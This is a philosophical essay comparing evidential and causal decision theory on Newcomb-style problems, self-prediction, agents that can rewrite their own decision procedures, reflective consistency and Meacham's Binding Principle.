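Someone might think that deliberating about a choice prevents an agent from predicting it. The odds at which a person would bet on an event usually show how likely she thinks it is. But if Johnny can bet on whether he will push the button, he can make sure that he wins. A large enough stake would give him a reason to push, so the odds he accepts may show what he wants to do instead of what he expects to do. And if he is already certain what he will do, it is unclear what he has left to decide.

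Joyce thinks that if an agent sees herself as free to do whatever she judges best, then finding that an act looks better should make her more confident that she will perform it. By this standard, Johnny's state of mind was flawed from the start, because he valued pushing at 8.9 but thought he was only 1.1% likely to push. Joyce says that no rational agent who regarded the choice as free would leave such a mismatch uncorrected.

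An evidentialist would have trouble giving up these probabilities, because the usual definition of conditional probability divides by one of them. Leonard Savage's theory assigns probabilities only to states of the world, and Lewis's formula for CDT doesn't include probabilities of choices either. But they are hard to avoid in Egan's case, where 90% of pushers are psychopaths and nobody else is. If Johnny assigns a 1% probability to being a psychopath, he must assign about 1.1% to pushing. If he can't assign a probability to pushing, it is hard to see how he can assign one to being a psychopath, and CDT needs that probability to evaluate his options.

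Frank Ramsey suggested a less drastic restriction. He held that a person's present choice is irrelevant to any past event from her own point of view, although other people, or she herself later, may treat it as a sign of the past. On this view, an agent might still predict her choice, but she could not use it as evidence of what a predictor has already done. Huttegger notes that an evidentialist who agreed with Ramsey would smoke and take both boxes, without needing the detailed self-knowledge that Eells required. But she would also buy a box in the Adversarial Offer. On Monday, she would treat a purchase on Tuesday as evidence that the box was empty, but on Tuesday she would stop doing so, despite having learned nothing new.

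## Agents that can rewrite their own decision procedure

An agent who foresees that she will later make what she now regards as a mistake can pay to avoid the choice, as the buyer in the Adversarial Offer does on Monday. A computer program with access to its own code may be able to fix the problem more directly, by replacing the procedure that would make the mistake. EDT and CDT can both be used to decide whether to replace the procedure, and under each theory the best choice is sometimes to stop following that theory.

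### One rewrite between two scans

Suppose an agent can rewrite her decision procedure on Tuesday. On Thursday she will play two standard Newcomb games, with the opaque boxes closed. In the Monday game, the predictor scanned her on Monday and has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty. In the Wednesday game, the predictor will scan her on Wednesday. Both predictors are 99% reliable about what she will do on Thursday, and the Monday predictor took into account any rewriting it expected her to do.

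A causalist in this position can't affect the contents of Monday's box. Let p be his probability that it is full. But Wednesday's scan will find whatever procedure he leaves in place, so he can cause that predictor to supply the million. The table compares three procedures by their total value on Tuesday, over both games:

| Procedure for Thursday | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
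| Both boxes in both games | p × $1,000,000 + $12,000 | $22,000 |
| One box in the Wednesday game only | p × $1,000,000 + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box in both games | p × $1,000,000 + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

CDT favours the second row. Without the rewrite, the causalist would take both boxes in both games, so he would pay up to $979,000 for it. He would not extend it to the Monday game, because that would cost him $1,000 without changing what is in Monday's box. If he could rewrite himself only on Wednesday night, after the second scan, he would pay nothing.

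An evidentialist doesn't need to pay for a rewrite if the boxes stay closed until she has chosen, because EDT already leads her to take one box in both games. If she is going to see inside the boxes on Thursday, however, she would then take both. To prevent that, she would pay up to about $979,000 for a rewrite in each game, including the Monday game, where the causalist pays nothing.

Her figures for the Monday game depend on her rewrite being evidence about Monday's scan, which it is if the predictor foresaw what she would do on Tuesday. If the predictor had recorded only her eye colour, which she already knows, rewriting herself would give her no evidence about the box, and EDT would recommend a procedure that takes both boxes in that game.

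Suppose she looks inside Monday's box on Tuesday, before she rewrites her decision procedure. The rewrite can then no longer give her any evidence about the million, so she won't commit to one-boxing in the Monday game, but she still will in the Wednesday game. If she had rewritten her procedure before looking, she would have taken one box in both games.

| | Monday game, box unseen on Tuesday | Monday game, box seen on Tuesday | Wednesday game |
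|---|---|---|---|
| A causalist arranges to take | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| An evidentialist arranges to take | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| An agent who was updateless before Monday takes | One box | One box | One box |

So neither theory leads its follower to become fully updateless. Under either one, she becomes an agent who ranks policies by the probabilities she had on Tuesday, which already reflect whatever she had learned by then. The same is true in Nesov's counterfactual mugging. Both theories recommend adopting a procedure on which she hands over the $100 if the coin toss and the predictor's examination are still to come on Tuesday, but not if she already knows then that the coin landed tails.

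Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, is named after the agent a causalist would write if he expected it to face Newcomb's problem. Whether such an agent takes one box or both depends on whether the rewrite can affect the prediction, not strictly on which comes first. Suppose the second predictor fills its box on Wednesday but uses a copy of the agent's code made on Monday. A rewrite on Tuesday can't change that copy, so the causalist would keep taking both boxes in that game too.

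Following CDT can make an agent easier to exploit, even if it can rewrite its own decision procedure. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a blackmailer with a virus obtains an AI system's original code before the system can rewrite itself, and uses the code to forecast whether the system would pay. If the system follows CDT, it regards the forecast as something it can no longer influence. It therefore sees nothing to gain from becoming a system that refuses, and remains one that would pay.

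The result is also somewhat arbitrary. A causalist who had rewritten himself on Sunday would take one box in the Monday game, while one who waited until Tuesday would take both, even if they were otherwise identical.

### Conditioning on the next act or the whole policy

How much an evidentialist would pay for a rewrite also depends on what she counts as evidence when she plans several steps ahead. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) extend both theories to agents who alternate between acting and observing. They find one natural way to do this for CDT and two for EDT.

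In all three versions, the agent values a policy by working through the observations it might lead to. She adds the utility of each observation to the value of what would follow it, and weights the total by the observation's probability. The versions use different probabilities:

- EDT, next act only: P(e | h, a)
- EDT, whole policy: P(e | h, a, π)
- CDT: P(e | h, do(a))

Here h is the history of acts and observations so far, a is the next act, e is the next observation and π is the rest of the policy. An evidentialist who uses the second formula asks how likely an observation is given everything she would do later, including her responses to observations she may never make. The distinction makes no difference for CDT, because intervening on later acts neither changes an earlier observation nor provides evidence about it. Past acts count as evidence in all three versions, so a causalist who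 has just taken one box can use his choice as evidence when he bets on what the predictor foresaw.

Everitt and his co-authors apply the three versions to a Newcomb game in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is 99% reliable, and the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

| Policy | EDT, next act only | EDT, whole policy | CDT |
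|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take one box whatever is there | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take both boxes whatever is there | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

In this model, looking is not evidence of what the predictor foresaw. An evidentialist who conditions only on her next act therefore assigns a probability of one half to the box being full if she looks, even though she knows that she will take both boxes afterwards. If she conditions on her whole policy, her later two-boxing already counts as evidence that the box is empty. Neither kind of evidentialist looks, but the first would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking and the second up to $979,000. The evidentialist in Wells's Viewcomb conditions on the whole policy.

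Under the whole-policy formula, looking and then taking one box is as good as not looking. But the agent can't count on carrying out that policy, since she will want both boxes once she has looked. Everitt and colleagues let an agent adopt only policies that she will still judge best at every later step, which rules this one out. So an evidentialist can take her whole policy into account without becoming updateless, because she ranks policies by what they indicate but ranks them again after each observation. The same requirement stops her from trying to keep the rain away by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains, since she would have no reason to do it once the rain came.

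The two kinds of evidentialist can also act differently. In another of the paper's examples, half of all agents have a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Being ill lowers an agent's utility by 10 units, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. The agent can see a doctor, which lowers her utility by 4 but removes the parasite if she has it. An agent who doesn't see the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if she is healthy, and has a 20% chance of meeting one if she is infected. An infected agent has an 80% chance of petting a kitten she meets, and a healthy agent has a 20% chance.

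Both kinds of evidentialist would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be a sign of infection. The one who conditions on her next act can't take this as good news until a kitten appears. She values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so she goes and loses 4 units instead. The one who conditions on her whole policy already counts it as good news that she would leave a kitten alone. She values staying away at about −3.5, so she doesn't go. (The exact figure depends on how the model treats agents who never meet a kitten and so never reveal what they would have done.) This looks like a poor reason to skip a medical test, since her plans about kittens do nothing to remove the parasite. Critics who accuse EDT of managing the news could cite it as another example.

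The paper also describes a contract, priced at $300,000, that obliges an agent to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Both kinds of evidentialist refuse it, because they will take one box anyway. The causalist signs if the predictor has yet to make its forecast, and then takes one box. By the paper's figures, he would pay at most $499,000 for the contract, because the model assumes that if he doesn't sign, he still thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. A causalist who knows that he would take both boxes without the contract should expect the predictor to foresee this, which raises his limit to about $979,000.

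### When a theory recommends itself

In 1982 Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so a decision theory can be used to make that choice. A theory is self-recommending if using it to make that choice selects the theory itself. Meacham (2010) makes this more exact in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. A theory is self-recommending for an agent with certain beliefs and desires if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the theory ranks highest for her.

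No sensible theory could pass this test for every agent. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will have forgotten it by the time she can bet, would rather always bet on heads than calculate afresh. Someone who expects to become greedy would rather not follow a theory that will then serve her greed. An alcoholic may think it best to go to the bar and drink nothing, but she should stay at home if she expects to give in. Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents who will conditionalise, keep the same desires and almost certainly do what their theory recommends.

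Even for these agents, neither EDT nor CDT is always self-recommending. EDT fails in the game with open boxes because, before seeing the contents, an evidentialist would rather be someone who leaves the $1,000 behind. To show that CDT can fail too, Meacham uses Satan's Apple, a puzzle from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

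Accepting any one piece gives Eve a little more apple and can't change whether she takes infinitely many, whatever she does about the others. So if she follows CDT, she accepts every piece and loses Eden, ending up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. EDT also recommends accepting each piece if she regards her choices as independent of one another. Both theories rank following a rule that stops after 100 pieces above accepting every piece.

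Infinite sequences are strange enough that one might not hold the result against either theory. Wells thinks EDT's failure is more worrying, because EDT also fails to recommend itself in Viewcomb and Newcomb Coin Toss, where the agent makes only two decisions and expects to remain rational throughout. But CDT also fails to recommend itself in finite cases. The causalist who pays $979,000 to become a one-boxer before Wednesday's scan faces only finitely many choices and expects to keep his memory and reason.

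Causalists can say that the Wednesday game is special because the predictor responds to the rewrite. That reply fails in Spencer's version of Newcomb Insurance, where the predictor makes its forecast before the agent chooses anything. There, a causalist who thinks the two forecasts equally likely accepts a sure loss of $15 when another plan guarantees him $25. If he could rewrite himself just before the first choice, he would end up $40 better off by adopting a procedure that carried out that plan than by remaining a causalist.

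### Does wanting a rewrite show that an agent is irrational?

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of his work on FDT, argues that a good decision procedure should be reflectively consistent. A procedure is reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. Any agent who is dynamically inconsistent is also reflectively inconsistent, since she wishes her later self would decide differently. People can be reflectively inconsistent as well as machines. An example is a person who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets that she is a two-boxer.

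Yudkowsky asks causalists to admit, as a matter of fact, that CDT is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. A causalist who expects to face the problem will want to add an exception to his decision procedure that tells him to take one box, unless he values his way of reasoning above any amount of money. Yudkowsky calls an agent with that preference trivially consistent, because the agent values the procedure regardless of what it achieves.

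Many causalists will admit this but deny that it matters, because a rational agent can have good reason to make herself irrational. Yudkowsky himself gives an example. A superintelligent being offers a mother two boxes, labelled A and B, and will kill her daughter unless she picks A solely because it comes first in the alphabet. The being can read her thoughts, so picking A to save her daughter would fail. If she can rewrite her own code, she should make herself choose alphabetically on this occasion. Yudkowsky doesn't think this shows that choosing alphabetically is more rational than considering consequences, but he would think less of a decision procedure that did not change in such an emergency.

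He therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only in fair problems, in much the same sense that he later used with Soares. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair but the mother's problem isn't. A causalist will reply that his payoff depends on a scan he can no longer affect as well as on what he does on Thursday, and that calling the problem fair assumes the scan doesn't matter.

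This reply is strongest in the Wednesday game, where the rewrite makes the predictor fill the box, at the cost of the $1,000 that the agent will leave behind on Thursday. All of the benefit comes from the effect on the predictor. So on Tuesday the causalist wants to rewrite himself in order to influence the predictor, just as he might want to bribe it. He still doesn't think that taking both boxes on Thursday would be a mistake, given what the box contains by then.

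Yudkowsky anticipates the point and thinks it proves too much. Agents who commit early to one-boxing end up with the same money as those who decide at the last minute to take one box, so it seems odd to call only the early ones rational. He compares a thought experiment he calls Newcomb's Soda, where the evidentialist needs a similar excuse. Half of the subjects drink a soda that creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half drink one that does the same for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

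After drinking the soda, an evidentialist values the two flavours at:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Before drinking the soda, she can commit herself to either flavour, and the commitment gives her no evidence about which soda she will get. Committing to chocolate is then worth $500,000 and committing to vanilla $501,000. She would pay up to $1,000 to make sure that she eats vanilla, even though she will want chocolate when the time comes. She might explain that the same choice provides different evidence before and after she drinks the soda. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who rejects this excuse should also reject the causalist's excuse that the same choice has different effects before and after the scan. He concedes that he hasn't yet made the full case for judging decisions only by their outcomes.

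The two excuses do not seem equally weak. Committing to vanilla affects only which ice cream the evidentialist eats, so her early preference counts directly against her later choice. The causalist's commitment before Wednesday's scan doesn't count against his later choice in this way, but his wish for a different procedure in Newcomb Insurance does, because the predictor has already finished and a rewrite could change only what he does. The demand for reflective consistency has the most force in cases like these, where the change affects only the agent's own choice, and each theory faces at least one.

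Even then, it doesn't show which procedure the agent should adopt. Yudkowsky says that an evidentialist or causalist who could rewrite herself would choose to imitate a follower of his theory on a large class of problems. He doesn't claim that a causalist who wants to add an exception for Newcomb's problem would be content with it, since she might prefer a third procedure. In the example with two scans there is such a procedure, and an agent who follows it takes both boxes in the Monday game.

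### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne draw a different lesson from Eve's misfortune. If she could bind herself to accept a hundred pieces and no more, EDT and CDT would both let her do so, and she would stay in Eden with nearly all of the apple. In their view, the story shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, not that there is anything wrong with the theories. Meacham turns this into a general claim, which its originators confirmed to him:

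According to the **Binding Principle**, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

"Binding" here means having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome a whole plan would have produced. Willpower doesn't count as binding, because an agent who uses it to stick to a plan that CDT later rejects is no longer following CDT. Elga pointed out to Meacham that the principle also needs a restriction, since otherwise it would excuse a rule that told agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Meacham suggests applying the principle only to theories whose advice depends on the agent's present probabilities, desires and options.

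This principle removes many of the objections to both theories. An evidentialist who can bind herself does well with open boxes, and in the baseball bets she commits to the Yankees before the predictor speaks. Each theory recommends itself to agents who can bind themselves. The principle also excuses causalists in the case of a traveller halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, whom Death will meet in one of the two cities. As he walks towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. Each city is an hour away, and jackals will come out to eat him in five hours, so he wanders in the desert for four hours. If he could bind himself to one city, he would go straight there and have a drink.

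One objection to CDT still applies when agents can bind themselves. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before the agent was born, no commitment could affect the forecast, so a causalist still ends up with $1,000. The Binding Principle removes the games in which evidentialists do badly but keeps this one, in which causalists do badly, so it helps evidentialists more in the argument about who ends up rich.

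An evidentialist whose earliest beliefs already included the contents of the box would bind herself to take both boxes and, like the causalist, would usually end up poor. Meacham denies that this revives the argument against EDT. The causalist expects one-boxers to end up richer than he will, but the evidentialist never expects them to end up richer than she will. If her box is empty and she has always known it, she correctly expects one-boxing to bring her nothing.

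Meacham still rejects the Binding Principle, because adding an option to a decision problem creates a different problem, and a theory's good advice in the new problem doesn't make up for its bad advice in the original. Causalists have sometimes defended CDT's behaviour in Death in Damascus by saying that the trouble disappears if the agent can toss a coin that Death can't predict. Meacham thinks this is no better than saying that it would disappear if the agent were omniscient. An agent who has neither the coin nor omniscience still needs to know what to do.

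He accepts a weaker principle. If no theory at all could avoid a bad result without binding, it is unfair to blame one theory in particular. But this doesn't protect EDT or CDT, because his own cohesive decision theory avoids these results. It ranks each comprehensive strategy S by

Σ P₀(w : S) · u₀(w)

where w is a possible way the world could be, and P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. In the evidential version, P₀(w : S) is the probability of w conditional on her following S. The causal version uses the probability that w would come about if she followed S. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation, without needing any device to bind her.

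In the example with two scans, both versions recommend one box in both games, provided that the agent existed before Monday and knew nothing special about the boxes at the start. The causal version still recommends both boxes if the predictor made its forecast before she was born. Meacham admits that using an agent's first probabilities seems arbitrary, and he prefers the ones she ought to have with no evidence. His theory also has strange consequences. The evidential version recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million, and the theory recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar, because it ranks strategies on the assumption that she will stick to them.

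Wells adds an objection based on his own game, Newcomb Coin Toss, where evidentialists pay $2,000 to avoid seeing a light and causalists don't. Neither group can bind itself in that game, so an inability to bind can't explain why the evidentialists end up poorer. This rules out the explanation that someone who accepts the Binding Principle would give. The weaker principle doesn't help evidentialists here, since CDT avoids the loss without binding.

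This is convincing as far as it goes, but causalists who rely on it must also accept it when it counts against CDT. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer who follows orthodox CDT pays 20 cents on Monday because he can't bind himself to leave the boxes alone on Tuesday. An evidentialist can't bind herself either, but she keeps her money. By Wells's reasoning, the inability to bind oneself doesn't explain why only the causalist pays, so the 20-cent loss counts against CDT.
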